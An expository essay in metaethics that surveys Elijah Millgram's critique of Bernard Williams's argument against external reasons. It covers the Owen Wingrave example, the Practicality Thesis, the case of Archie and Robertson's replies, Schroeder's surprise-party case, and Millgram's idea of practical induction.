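# Millgram's critique of Bernard Williams's argument against external reasons

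## Owen Wingrave and Williams's argument against external reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person cares about. Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, thought they do. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he argued that someone has a reason to do a thing only if it connects with a motive he already has or could reach from his existing motives by thinking well. Elijah Millgram replied in "Williams' Argument Against External Reasons" (1996) that the argument fails because a person can have a reason he is unable to appreciate. The dispute matters to ethics because, if Williams is right, a thoroughly callous man may have no reason to be kind.

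Williams's main example comes from a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten made into an opera. Owen Wingrave's family wants him to join the army. All his male ancestors were soldiers, and family pride requires him to be one too. Owen hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead elsewhere. The family could have expressed their view by saying that there is a reason for Owen to join. Williams adds that they would not take this back if they learned that no amount of good reasoning from Owen's own motives would lead him to enlist.

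The word "reason" can mean a motivating reason or a normative one. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acts. If Owen enlisted to stop the quarrelling, for example, that would be his motivating reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. Owen's family thinks he has a normative reason to enlist. Williams and Millgram are also arguing about normative reasons, as is everyone in the wider debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) surveys. Their dispute is separate from motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required thereby has some motivation to do it. Owen makes no such judgement.

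Williams distinguishes two readings of "there is a reason for Owen to join". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if Owen has some motive that joining would serve. On the external reading, it can be true whatever his motives are. The Wingraves would stand by their claim even after admitting that Owen has no such motive, so they must mean it externally. Reasons internalism is the view that an agent has a reason to act only if the reason is suitably related to the agent's motivation. Reasons externalism is the view that some reasons don't require this relation.

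### Deliberating from S

Williams calls everything that can motivate an agent the agent's subjective motivational set, or S. He mostly writes about desires, but S also includes loyalties, projects, habits of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, and none of these has to be selfish. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, suggests that Williams focuses on desires largely because he wrote his paper as a reply to Martin Hollis, whose own paper was about desire and reason. The version of Williams's paper that most people read leaves out the references to Hollis.

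On the simplest internal theory, a person has a reason to do whatever would serve one of his desires. Williams thinks this is too simple, and his first example involves a false belief. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. It seems very odd to say that he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Yet if he does drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that it is gin explain his action in exactly the way that reasons explain actions, and the explanation would have the same form if the belief were true. Someone who cared only about explanation might therefore conclude that he has a reason to drink petrol. Williams disagrees because he thinks claims about reasons also concern the agent's rationality. On his account, an element of S gives no reason if it depends on a false belief or if the agent is wrong in thinking that the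 act would serve it.

So people can think they have a reason when they don't, and can have a reason without knowing it. The man thinks he has a reason to drink what he has been given, but he doesn't. He also has a reason not to drink it that he doesn't know about, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams points out, he wouldn't want it if he learned what it was.

The simple theory also leaves out much of practical reasoning. Williams thinks that finding out that one thing causes another is not yet practical reasoning. Deliberation includes working out which way of satisfying a motive would be most convenient or pleasant, fitting several aims together by doing one before another, and deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more. It can also settle what an aim amounts to, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would be entertaining.

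Imagination matters most for the later argument because it changes S itself. Someone may want a thing only because he has never pictured it properly, and lose the desire when he does. Imagining something concretely can also create a new desire. If a young man who had never thought about soldiering came to see vividly what the comradeship would be like, and found himself drawn to it, Williams could say that the man had a reason to look into it all along. Williams sets no firm limit on this process, and thinks that rational thought shades gradually into inspiration and even conversion.

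In a later essay, *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), Williams summarized this as the idea of a sound deliberative route, a course of correct deliberation that starts from the agent's actual motivations and ends in a conclusion to act. He holds that without such a route there is no reason. This is only a necessary condition, so it does not imply that every whim supplies a reason. Nor does the agent have to think about his own S while deliberating. Queloz compares S to the eyes, which a person needs to see but which do not appear in what he sees. Someone moved by the thought that every human being deserves equal consideration is thinking about human beings, even if the thought moves him only because of what is in his S.

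Even on this generous view, a person may have no reason to pursue something he needs. Williams considers a patient who needs a medicine but denies any interest in his health. He says we usually still tell such a person that he has a reason to take it, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. If we gave up that suspicion, and no false belief were involved, he would have no internal reason to take it.

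### The argument in three premises

Williams's case against external reasons turns on explanation. If a consideration is a reason to act, someone could act for it, and then it would help to explain what he did. Suppose it were true that family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist. It was true while Owen was wholly unmoved, so its truth alone cannot explain his enlisting if he ever does. Nothing explains an intentional action, Williams writes, "except something that motivates him so to act". Most readers have found roughly the following argument here, where A is any agent and R any fact:

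1. R is a reason for A to do something only if A can do it for the reason R. (This is the Practicality Thesis.)
2. A can do it for the reason R only if R can motivate A to do it.
3. R can motivate A to do it only if A already has a motive that the act would serve.

It follows that R is a reason for A only if A already has a motive that the act would serve, which is reasons internalism. An external reason is supposed to hold without such a motive, so there are no external reasons. To fit Williams's text, "can" has to cover what A would do after sound deliberation, since otherwise nobody would have a reason he had failed to notice.

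Millgram attacks premise (1) with the case of a man too insensitive to see his own reason. Sobel (2001) also attacks it, arguing in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* that the premise is either too weak to support the conclusion or merely restates it. If the premise requires only that R move A in some possible situation, it excludes almost nothing, since a situation in which brain surgery leaves A longing to count blades of grass would qualify. If it requires that R be able to move A after sound deliberation from his actual S, it is internalism itself, and Williams has given the externalist no argument for it.

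Sobel also thinks the premise is false. He imagines a taste that is worth having exactly once. People who have tried it would advise their earlier selves to try it, though the thought of the taste itself could never move them, before or after. The example is a bit delicate, since a newcomer could try it because a friend told him it was worth it, and one might call that acting for the reason in question. Sobel admits that reasons nobody could both have and act on are more contentious than reasons that merely disappear once the agent is well informed.

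Few people object to premise (2) on its own, but Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, objects to the step from there to premise (3). "Something that motivates" may mean whatever inner cause gets a person to act, and intentional action obviously needs one. But Williams needs it to mean an element of S that the action serves, and it isn't obvious that intentional action needs one of those. Cohon gives the example of a man who makes his usual packed lunch out of habit, on an evening when he knows he will eat in a restaurant the next day. He makes it intentionally, and habit explains why he does, but it serves nothing he wants.

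The packed lunch is a good counterexample to Williams's sentence about intentional action. It is weaker against premise (3), which concerns acting for a reason, because the man isn't acting for any good reason. Cohon sees this and accepts that the externalist still needs an example of action that is plainly rational and does not depend on S.

Other critics of premise (3) have tried to supply one. Thomas Nagel and Stephen Darwall held that a belief about one's reasons can motivate a person without a prior desire. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (Finlay 2009) collects these objections, along with the point that even if motivation always needs a desire, deliberation might produce a new desire that does not derive from existing ones.

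The strength of premise (3) depends on what S includes. If S includes only desires and similar states, the premise is a substantial theory of motivation, and Williams gives no argument for it. If S includes every disposition to respond to a consideration, the premise is close to trivial, but the conclusion then excludes much less. Christine Korsgaard, a defender of Kant's ethics, can accept that conclusion, because if pure practical reason can move people, then everyone's S includes the capacity to be moved by it. Williams agreed. Kant thought that correct deliberation from any S would lead to the demands of morality, and Williams came to describe him as a limiting case of internalism. Millgram suspects that the argument looks strong only to someone who already accepts instrumentalism, the view that all practical reasoning is about how to satisfy desires the agent already has.

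### What would Owen come to believe?

Williams has another argument, which begins by conceding a good deal to the externalist. Suppose Owen comes to believe that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason for him to enlist, and he enlists. Williams allows that this belief could explain the enlisting. But a man with this belief has the feelings and dispositions that go with it, so Owen now has an internal reason. His case after the change therefore doesn't show what the externalist claims was true of him before it. So Williams asks what Owen came to believe when he came to believe that there was a reason for him to enlist.

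If a stirring speech from his father left Owen both believing that he has a reason to enlist and wanting to do so, no externalist would be satisfied. The externalist wants Owen to acquire the motive because he comes to believe he has a reason, and to believe this because he is considering the matter aright, which Williams takes to mean deliberating correctly. The external reason statement then has to imply that Owen would come to want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he started with. But on Williams's view, deliberation has to start from a motive Owen already has. If he has one that would lead him to want to enlist, his reason was internal all along. If he has no such motive, Williams sees no way for him to reach the new one rationally.

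One reply is that any rational agent has a standing disposition to do whatever he believes there is reason to do. Williams answers that this only postpones the question, because the disposition applies only once Owen believes that he has a reason, and the puzzle was what that belief could be and how it could be true. Jay Wallace has objected, in a passage that Finlay quotes, that the disposition is meant to explain how the belief produces a motive, not to supply the belief's content. An externalist can explain the content by saying that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, and that this can't be analysed further. Williams would find this unhelpful, but he doesn't show that it is incoherent.

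Cohon's objection here seems stronger. Williams leaves the limits of rational deliberation vague, and he reasonably says that this isn't a problem for an internalist, since it only makes it vague what reasons people have. But he also wants to show that no rational process could give Owen a motive unconnected with his present ones, and that is hard to show without saying where rational deliberation stops.

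Williams allows that the family can call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, or tell him that things would be better if he joined the army. They may be expressing a hope that something in him will respond after all. But Williams thinks they can't accuse him of irrationality once they have given up any claim about his motives, and he calls that accusation "bluff".

John McDowell objects to the step in Williams's argument that equates considering the matter aright with deliberating correctly. In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), he takes the issue to bear on ethical reasons in particular, since these evidently fail to move some people. People often come to care about ethical considerations through upbringing, or later in life through something more like conversion, and neither is reasoning from what they cared about before. McDowell argues that such a change can still lead someone to see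 things correctly, and so to recognise a reason that was there before he could see it. "He has a reason" might therefore be true of someone even if no deliberation from his present S would lead him to recognise that reason.

This lets the externalist answer the question about belief without relying on a magical kind of reasoning that starts from nothing. But the answer requires some way to distinguish coming to see matters rightly from merely coming to see them differently. If Owen came round to military honour, the Wingraves would no doubt say that his eyes had opened. McDowell can say that they would be wrong, but that judgement would rest on a view of what is really worth caring about, and the psychology of conversion does not provide such a view.

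Williams conceded to McDowell that he had been wrong to make so much of the word "irrational", but he did not concede the main point. He held that a statement about a person's reasons should say something about that person in particular, whereas what a virtuous person would care about is a fact about virtue. He added that people's faults give them reasons that the virtuous lack. For example, a man with a bad temper may have good reason to stay away from an argument that a calmer man could join. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to infer a person's reasons from the motives of an ideally good person. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others have made the same criticism of Williams, since some people seem to have reasons because they cannot deliberate soundly.

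### Finlay's rereading

Stephen Finlay thinks almost everyone has misread the 1979 paper. He sorts the usual reconstructions by what "can" means and by how wide S is, and finds that each of the four resulting arguments either assumes what it should prove or relies on a claim Williams never defends. The reconstructions also fit the text badly. If S is narrow, it is hard to see why Williams grants so readily that a belief about reasons can motivate. If S is as wide as possible, it is strange that he describes deliberation as starting from motives, because nobody deliberates from a bare disposition to respond to something.

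On Finlay's alternative reading, Williams's argument is about what "reason" means. Donald Davidson had proposed in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action are the beliefs and desires that explain it. The petrol drinker is a problem for this proposal, since his reasons explain what he does without justifying it. As Finlay reads him, Williams repairs the proposal by holding that "R is a reason for A to act" means that R explains why A would be motivated to act if he deliberated soundly. For example, the fact that the glass contains gin is a reason to drink from it because it explains why a gin-lover who had his facts right would be moved to drink. And since the reason is a reason *for A*, A himself must be able to arrive at the explanation by deliberating.

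An external reason would then have to explain A's motivation independently of everything in A's subjective motivational set S, and nothing does that. Owen may come to believe that the family tradition is a reason to enlist, and this belief may lead him to do so. But if he has no disposition that would let the tradition itself move him, the tradition does not explain why he would enlist after sound deliberation, so his belief is false.

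Objections to premise (3) mostly miss this argument, because it allows that beliefs about reasons can motivate and doesn't depend on a theory that only desires can. It is less certain that this is Williams's own argument. Williams wrote in 1995 that McDowell had set out the main argument, and McDowell states it in roughly the usual way. Finlay replies that Williams immediately went on to complain of a misunderstanding. The encyclopedia article presents the new reading sympathetically, but Finlay co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support.

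Critics of premise (1) must now dispute the proposed meaning of "reason", because the Practicality Thesis follows from it and is no longer a bare assumption that an externalist can decline. If a reason is an explanation that the agent could reach by sound deliberation, then he must be able to act for it. Finlay says that Williams is therefore immune to Millgram's kind of counterexample, in which someone has a reason only because he cannot deliberate soundly. Williams would deny that this is an internal reason. Finlay supports this with a remark in the 1979 paper that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if its relevance to his actions is "fairly close and immediate". But Williams made that remark about people who are ignorant of a fact. Extending it to people who lack a capacity requires further support, which comes from the proposed meaning of "reason".

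Finlay himself calls that meaning presumably the weakest point in the argument. Even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it might explain why acting would be good, which is closer to Finlay's own view. It then need not be connected to what would move the agent. A definition also has to fit the way people use the word. If it is clearly right to say that a man has a reason he could never recognise, that counts against both the definition and premise (1). Williams could still reply that we are describing the man loosely, so the critic needs a case in which that description is very hard to give up.

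## Archie, the man too insensitive to see his own reason

Millgram offers Archie as a counterexample to the Practicality Thesis. Archie's insensitivity makes his life worse. He can tell that things are going badly, but his insensitivity stops him from seeing why. When people he knows are grieving, he would do well to keep away, since he will only make things worse. Millgram concludes that Archie's insensitivity gives him a reason to keep away. Robertson (2019) quotes the passage, which is set at a funeral, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*.

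Archie cannot appreciate this reason. He would have to think something like "I had better stay away, because if I go I'll upset everyone". But a man who could think that "would ipso facto be sensitive enough not to have these reasons", as Millgram writes in a passage Robertson quotes. Such a man could go to the funeral and say something kind without upsetting anyone.

Robertson points out that Archie's insensitivity can't be the whole reason for him not to go to the funeral. It counts against going only because it would show there and upset people. That would be bad for the mourners, and it would also be one more thing that makes Archie's own life worse. The distinction between these reasons is important, and Robertson treats them separately, but mostly discusses the one about the mourners.

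The argument about Owen Wingrave starts from the Practicality Thesis, that a fact is a reason for someone only if he can act for that reason. Archie has a reason he can't act for, so he is a counterexample if "can" covers only what someone can do as he is. Williams uses "can" more broadly, since on his account the man with the glass of petrol has a reason he doesn't know about. That man could find out about his reason and would still have it. But anything that enabled Archie to act for his reason would also take the reason away.

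Other philosophers have produced cases with this structure. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, discusses several, including Robert Johnson's example of a man who is convinced that he is James Bond. His delusion is an excellent reason to see a psychiatrist, but if that fact could move him, he would no longer be deluded. Archie's case is less conclusive. Nobody can be convinced that he is James Bond and also recognise that this is a delusion, whereas Archie could believe that he is insensitive if enough former friends had told him so. On Millgram's description, he still couldn't appreciate that this gives him a reason. So the objection rests on a claim about insensitivity that may be false of many insensitive people.

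Millgram's argument depends on Archie's insensitivity being what he calls a "deliberative incapacity". If Archie simply had no desire that staying away would serve, Williams could answer that Archie has no reason to stay away, as Owen has none to enlist. On Robertson's reading, Millgram grants that Archie has such a desire, for instance the desire that his life should go better, but Archie can't see what bears on it. Like the bad-tempered man in Williams's reply to McDowell, Archie has a reason because of his fault, but Archie's fault also keeps him from seeing that reason.

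Archie's case fits the simplest internal theory, on which people have reason to do whatever would serve their desires, because staying away would serve one of his. But it is a problem for Williams's argument, and also for his own version of internalism if a sound deliberative route has to be one the agent could actually follow. Williams cannot easily treat Archie as a rare exception because, as Robertson notes, if the Practicality Thesis fails for some reasons, the argument shows only that the others depend on the agent's motives.

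### Does Archie have the reason?

Way and Whiting say in *Reasons and Guidance* (2016) that the most familiar reply to cases like this is to deny that the agent has the reason at all. It would be good if Archie stayed away, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to. Similarly, when the soil is dry, it would be good if a gardener called Lilian turned on the sprinkler or if it rained, but only Lilian, and not the clouds, has a reason to water the garden. So having a reason to do something requires more than that the result would be good, and it may require the ability to act for that reason.

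An obvious objection is that a normative reason just is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and the mourners' distress plainly counts in favour of Archie's staying away. Robertson accepts that it does, but he thinks a consideration can favour someone's doing a thing without being a reason for them to do it. If we will go hungry unless bears and termites leave our food alone, that counts in favour of their leaving it alone, but it would be overblown to say that they have a normative reason to do so. Something has to limit whom a reason applies to, and the Practicality Thesis is one candidate.

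Baize (2012), in *Bernard Williams's Internalism*, bases an interpretation of Williams on a similar idea. He distinguishes the reasons there are for a person to act from the reasons the person has, and says that a person has only those reasons he is capable of acting on. There may be a reason for a man to swim the Atlantic, but if he would drown in the first few miles, he doesn't have that reason. Baize applies this to Russ Shafer-Landau's example of a melancholic woman who can't bring herself to go out and make friends, though friends would lift her melancholy. He says there is a reason for her to go out, but she doesn't have it. One could say the same of Archie and the funeral.

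This saves the Practicality Thesis by conceding most of what the externalist wanted. Baize accepts that on his reading internalism is compatible with reasons that don't depend on anyone's motives, and he expects some people to call it trivial. The reading also fits the Owen example badly, since the disputed claim was that *there is* a reason for Owen to join the army.

The swimmer is a poor guide to Archie in any case, because the swimmer can't do the thing at all. Archie can easily stay at home, and would if there were something good on television. He just can't stay at home *for this reason*. As Way and Whiting point out, one can hold that nobody has a reason to do what he can't do, and still allow that someone may have a reason to do something he can do, but not for that reason. Robertson himself thinks it hasty to deny that Archie has the reason before learning more about him.

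### Joyce's reply and the idealized Archie

Richard Joyce defends Williams in the chapter "Internal and external reasons" of *The Myth of Morality* (2001). His view is weaker than Williams's, because he would drop the claim that people have reasons *only* where informed and correct deliberation would motivate them. He wants to leave room for other reasons, such as those based on a justified but false belief, so he could perhaps have conceded Millgram's example. Instead, according to Robertson, Joyce argues that Archie can act for his reason in the relevant sense. Archie has a motive that staying away would serve. He won't act for the reason, because he deliberates badly, but "possible" should cover what he could do with full information and no deliberative flaws.

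Robertson finds this ad hoc. Archie's insensitivity is a general condition, and someone who is generally unable to see that a fact is a reason also cannot act for that reason. Joyce therefore needs to argue for counting Archie's motives but ignoring his incapacity when we ask what is possible for him. This objection is a bit hard on Joyce, since Williams corrected for false beliefs and bad reasoning long before Millgram wrote. But in Archie's case, the correction also changes what would happen at the funeral.

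Way and Whiting have a better-motivated sense of "can". Andy Murray can't serve while his racket is in the hold of the plane, but he still has the ability to serve. They think a reason requires only a general ability like this, which they describe as the ability to follow a pattern of reasoning that the case exemplifies. Archie probably has it, at least for the reason that concerns his own life. He takes the bus because it will get him where he wants to go, and "staying away will make my life go better, so I'll stay away" follows the same pattern.

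But Williams could hardly welcome this rescue. Way and Whiting admit that Owen might sign up for tennis tournaments out of pride. He would then have the general ability to sign up for things out of pride, and their version of the thesis would not rule out family pride as a reason for him to join the army. They suggest that it would at least be a very weak one.

In *Way and Whiting on Elusive Reasons*, Rossi argues that this general ability isn't enough. Way and Whiting had supported their loose reading with the example of Elliot, who lacks the concept of iron. The fact that spinach contains iron seems to be a reason for him to eat it, although he can't reason from that fact. Rossi replies that Elliot could learn what iron is and then eat his spinach for that reason, so the example doesn't require a loose reading. If Millgram has described Archie correctly, Archie can't do the equivalent,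 because learning to appreciate his reason would destroy it. Rossi also thinks that to respond to a fact as a reason, one must be able to reason from that particular fact. If so, cases like Archie's remain a serious difficulty for the thesis.

Another reply imagines a man with Archie's motives who deliberates well, whom Robertson calls Archie+. Archie+ would see what Archie's insensitivity does to people and could stay away because of it. So Archie can act for the reason in the sense that he could if he deliberated better.

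Millgram anticipated this in a footnote, which Robertson quotes in part. Archie+ has the same motives as Archie, and if these have little to do with helping other people, Archie+ probably won't notice what is important about the situation or think it through helpfully. Robertson objects that this moves the fault from Archie's deliberation to his motives. If Archie cares too little about other people, he is much more like Owen, and an internalist can comfortably deny that he has the reason. If Archie cares enough but thinks badly, Archie+ will avoid his mistakes.

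This criticism of the footnote seems correct, but it relies on a sharper distinction between thinking and caring than Williams draws. Williams's S includes emotional habits as well as desires, and insensitivity looks like an emotional habit. If insensitivity belongs to S, a man with Archie's S will be insensitive however well he reasons. That helps Millgram against Archie+, but it also makes Archie's blindness a fact about his motives, as Williams would want.

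Another difficulty is that Archie+ would probably go to the funeral, since he wouldn't upset anyone and so has no reason to stay away. We could instead ask what Archie+ would want *Archie* to do, which is surely to stay at home. Michael Smith has a theory like this, on which a person's reasons depend on what his perfectly rational counterpart would want him to do. But Paakkunainen points out that the counterpart might want him to do something even if no good deliberation could lead him to act on those reasons. So Smith's theory can imply that Archie has a reason to stay at home, but only if we reject the Practicality Thesis.

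### Acting under a description

Robertson's own defence begins with the observation that a single reason usually depends on several facts. Ann, for example, has a reason to take her umbrella because it is raining, she is going out to a party, she would be uncomfortable there in wet clothes, and the umbrella will keep her dry. She can act for that reason while thinking only "it's raining", and she may not know some of the facts it depends on. In one version of the example, her umbrella had stopped being waterproof, but a friend has waxed it without her knowledge.

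So Robertson proposes that a person acts for a reason when he acts under a description that suitably refers to the reason, or to at least one of the facts behind it, and that shows the act in a favourable light. The Practicality Thesis then requires only that the person could act under some such description, even if it isn't the one a philosopher would use to state the reason.

Suppose someone you trust tells you that there is a good reason to go into the next room, and you go. Robertson also holds that you act for the reason this person had in mind, perhaps that an old friend is there, even though you don't know what it is. Archie could likewise stay at home because someone he trusts has told him that he has a reason to. Robertson says this possibility would be enough to save the thesis, then moves on to cases he finds more interesting.

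Way and Whiting doubt an earlier proposal along these lines by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, because it makes a person's own reasons opaque to him. It also relies on the controversial assumption that if two phrases pick out the same fact, we can swap one for the other when we say why he acted. If Archie stays in on his brother's advice, he will explain that his brother told him there was a good reason to. It is at least strained to insist that he stayed in because he would have upset the mourners.

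### Robertson's four Archies

Millgram doesn't specify how insensitive Archie is, and Robertson fills this in by describing four men.

Archie 1 has failed to notice that it is nasty to upset people. When someone tells him, he understands and stays away for that reason. Archie 2 may need more persuading, but he finds it unpleasant when others upset him, and he thinks this gives them a reason not to upset him. To be consistent, he must think the same about his own behaviour. If he can see that, he can stay away because he knows how unpleasant it is to be upset.

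Millgram would answer that Archie 2 is now too sensitive to have the reason. Robertson replies that insensitivity comes in types and degrees. A man may know that he tends to say awful things, and see that this is a reason to avoid certain situations, but still have the tendency. This predicament is very common, and it seems to be the strongest point in Robertson's defence. Millgram's "ipso facto" is wrong about ordinary insensitive people, so he needs an Archie whose insensitivity is extreme.

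Archie 3 is even more insensitive. He can't see other people's distress as a reason for anything, but he does care how his own life goes. Someone could explain to him that it is going badly because everyone dislikes him for upsetting them. Robertson accepts that this gives Archie 3 only a prudential reason, when the reason in question was about the mourners. So he adds another lesson, that Archie 3's life will improve only if he treats people well for their own sake, because pretending to respect them probably won't work for long.

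This further lesson isn't very convincing, because someone can learn that it pays to care about people without yet caring about them. Robertson allows in a note that the change may take time, as it does with children, and that Archie 3 might in this way acquire reasons he previously lacked. But if he lacked the reason on the day of the funeral, Robertson has shown only how Archie 3 might come to have it later, not that he could have acted for it then.

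The prudential reason may be enough, though. Millgram introduced Archie as a man whose insensitivity makes his own life worse. If that is the source of the reason, Archie 3 can act on it as soon as someone convinces him, while remaining as insensitive as ever. A man who skips funerals because he keeps losing friends at them has not become considerate. Archie 3 therefore still has the reason after he comes to appreciate it, and the counterexample fails.

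If the reason comes from the mourners' distress, Archie may well be too insensitive to appreciate it. But then it is unclear whether the reason connects with anything he cares about, and an internalist will deny that he has it. Millgram needs a single reason that Archie's motives support and that he would lose if he came to appreciate it, and it is hard to find one in the example.

That leaves Archie 4, who can't appreciate any of the considerations that people put to him and can't act under any such description. Robertson concludes that he has no reason to stay away. It would be good for the mourners if he did, and the same facts might be reasons for someone less insensitive. But Archie 4 is so different from the rest of us that these reasons don't apply to him, just as they don't apply to a wild creature.

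Robertson says openly that this is what the Practicality Thesis implies. If that were his only ground, he would be begging the question, because Millgram brought Archie in to test the thesis. His other grounds are not very strong. Archie 4 isn't much like a bear, since nothing in the description stops him from booking a dentist's appointment because his tooth hurts, or taking an umbrella because it's raining. Robertson also argues that telling Archie 4 about the reason would have no practical effect, and suggests that Williams may be right to call such insistence bluff. But that only shows that telling him is pointless. He could still have the reason, and this might matter to a brother deciding whether to mention the date of the funeral.

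Paakkunainen argues more generally for tying reasons to deliberation: if good, well-informed deliberation could ignore a person's reasons, we couldn't make sense of the special authority of reasons. But she also notes that many internalists and externalists accept some such link, and disagree about whether the agent himself must be motivationally capable of deliberating well. Archie 4 isn't capable of it, so her argument doesn't settle his case.

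Robertson's verdict is also hard to reconcile with what he says about testimony. A man can be completely insensitive to other people's feelings and still take advice. If Archie 4 stays at home because his brother says there is a good reason to, on Robertson's account he acts for that reason, and the Practicality Thesis gives no ground for denying that he has it. The thesis would give such a ground only if he were also unresponsive to advice, and few insensitive people are.

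So Robertson's denial begs the question if he offers it as proof that Millgram is wrong about Archie 4, but not if he claims only that so extreme a case is not a clear counterexample, which is the claim he ends with. That weaker claim seems right. Someone who already thinks that reasons depend on what a person can respond to can easily say that Archie 4 lacks this reason. It is much harder to say the same of Mark Schroeder's Nate, who loves surprise parties and has nothing wrong with his deliberation.

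## Nate's surprise party and whether all practical reasoning serves desire

Nate loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. His friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him, and he suspects nothing. Schroeder, who introduced the case in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), thinks there is a reason for Nate to go in. But nobody could get him to go in for that reason, because "as soon as you tell him about it, it will go away" (quoted in Robertson). The party can't surprise Nate once he knows about it.

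It seems arbitrary to deny that Nate has the reason. If he loved poker and there was a game in the living room, that would be a reason to go in, and Schroeder sees no ground for treating surprise parties differently. Imagining a Nate who deliberates better, as one can with Archie, doesn't help either, because Nate's deliberation is already fine and more information would spoil the party.

Robertson replies that Nate can act for the reason under another description. If a trusted friend tells Nate that he will enjoy himself in the living room, Nate can go in because of that, and his enjoyment is one of the facts the reason depends on. One might object that Nate would do the same if the friend were lying and the room were empty. Robertson answers that there would then be no such reason for Nate to act on, whereas in the actual case the party makes the friend's statement true.

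This may save the Practicality Thesis, but in a form too weak to help Williams. Robertson also counts Nate as acting for the reason when Nate knows only that there is some good reason to go in. By that standard, if family honour were a reason for Owen Wingrave to enlist, he could act for it because a trusted uncle had told him only that there was a good reason to enlist. The thesis would then give no ground for denying that family honour is a reason for him.

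### Basing reasons on desire without the Practicality Thesis

It was hard to say how Archie's reason related to anything he cared about. Nate's reason obviously depends on his love of surprise parties, and he would lose the reason if he came to dislike them. So his case doesn't help someone who thinks reasons are independent of desire, and Schroeder himself thinks they depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on internal and external reasons, which he wrote with Finlay, separates two claims that people often treat as one. One is that a reason must be able to motivate the agent under suitable conditions, and the other is that the agent must have a desire that the act would serve. Schroeder accepts the claim about desire but no substantial version of the claim about motivation.

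Sobel had already reached a similar position in 2001, starting from theories of what is good for a person. On one such theory, the best life for someone is the one he would want if he knew all about his options. But a fully informed person may have a refined palate and prize an expensive wine that tastes just like a cheap one to his ordinary self. The expensive wine is no better for his ordinary self. A fully informed person also wouldn't want more information, though learning can be good for the rest of us. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want his *ordinary* self to want. Sobel thinks a desire-based theory of reasons should likewise treat the ideal deliberator as an adviser, as Michael Smith's theory does.

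An adviser can recognize someone else's reason without having that reason himself. Sobel calls a reason fragile if a person would lose it by becoming ideally informed, and superfragile if he could never both have it and be moved by it. Nate's reason looks superfragile, at least if going in on a friend's advice doesn't count as being moved by the party. No sound deliberation from Nate's S leads to this reason, so Williams would have to classify it as external, even though Nate has it only because of what is in his S. Sobel concludes that the best desire-based theories must accept external reasons in Williams's sense.

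It is also possible to accept internalism and deny that reasons come from desire. Sobel illustrates this with Groundhog Day. By American tradition, a groundhog that retreats into its hole on 2 February means six more weeks of winter, but nobody thinks the groundhog makes the winter last. Similarly, what a person would want after sound deliberation might reliably indicate his reasons without being what makes them reasons. Sobel thinks the interesting dispute between Williams and Kantians like Korsgaard is about what makes something a reason, and settling whether internalism is true would not resolve that dispute.

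A counterexample to the Practicality Thesis therefore refutes Williams's argument, at least in its usual form, but it doesn't refute the claim that made the dispute matter to ethics. Someone who bases reasons on desire can accept everything Millgram says about Archie and still hold that a callous man has no reason to be kind if kindness would serve none of his desires. To resist that conclusion, Millgram needs to show that some reasons don't come from desire.

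### Why people resist the counterexample

In the second half of his 1996 paper, Millgram asks why people are reluctant to accept his counterexample. He considers the likely motives and concludes that only instrumentalism, the view that all practical reasoning is about how to satisfy existing desires, still supports the reluctance. If instrumentalism is true, nobody could reason their way to a reason unconnected to their existing desires, and it is tempting to infer that there are no such reasons.

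But instrumentalism supports this inference only if people have no reasons beyond those they could reason their way to, and the example of Nate's party puts that in doubt. An instrumentalist can say that Nate has a reason to go in, and that Archie has a reason to stay away if staying away would serve one of his desires. So Millgram's diagnosis seems to explain why people resist reasons unconnected with desire better than it explains why they resist reasons the agent can't appreciate.

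The diagnosis does lead to the right issue, though, which is whether any practical inference aims at something other than satisfying desire. Millgram thinks some does, and he calls it practical induction. He gives a detailed example in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993). Michelle looked after plants in offices, and one of her trees had lost nearly all its leaves. Part of her job was to avoid expensive replacements, so she tried to save it. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. Michelle found this thrilling. She came to want to look after trees and then, more generally, to want the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and she decided that her next job would involve it.

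Michelle started with a reason to do with costs and ended with a new aim, which she could defend by describing what the work had been like. Millgram compares this to ordinary induction, in which a person finds that one thing was worth doing, then another like it, and concludes that things of that kind are worth doing.

Induction starts from observations, and Millgram thinks pleasure provides them. Someone who looks in the refrigerator and sees milk comes to believe there is milk there without inferring it from other beliefs. On Millgram's account, taking pleasure in an activity is an equally direct judgement that the activity is desirable. Beliefs based on looking and judgements of this kind can both be wrong, but they are normally good evidence.

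### Can an instrumentalist explain Michelle?

An instrumentalist will say that Michelle only discovered how to satisfy a desire she already had. One defense of this view is that if she had imagined the work vividly enough, perhaps she would have wanted to do it before she started. Millgram rejects this defense, and it does seem weak. If she had imagined the work as wet and tedious, she would have stayed indifferent, and that picture would have been wrong because of how the work turned out when she did it. Imagination can substitute for experience only when it is accurate, and people often cannot tell whether it is when the kind of activity is new to them.

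Millgram also rejects the appeal to dispositional desires, which holds that Michelle had the desire all along but nothing had yet triggered it. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, shows how an instrumentalist might develop this appeal by suggesting, as a first approximation, that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully represented it to herself. This might have been true of Michelle years before she met the tree. But being disposed to acquire a desire is different from having it, since otherwise anyone who would be hooked by a first cigarette would already want to smoke.

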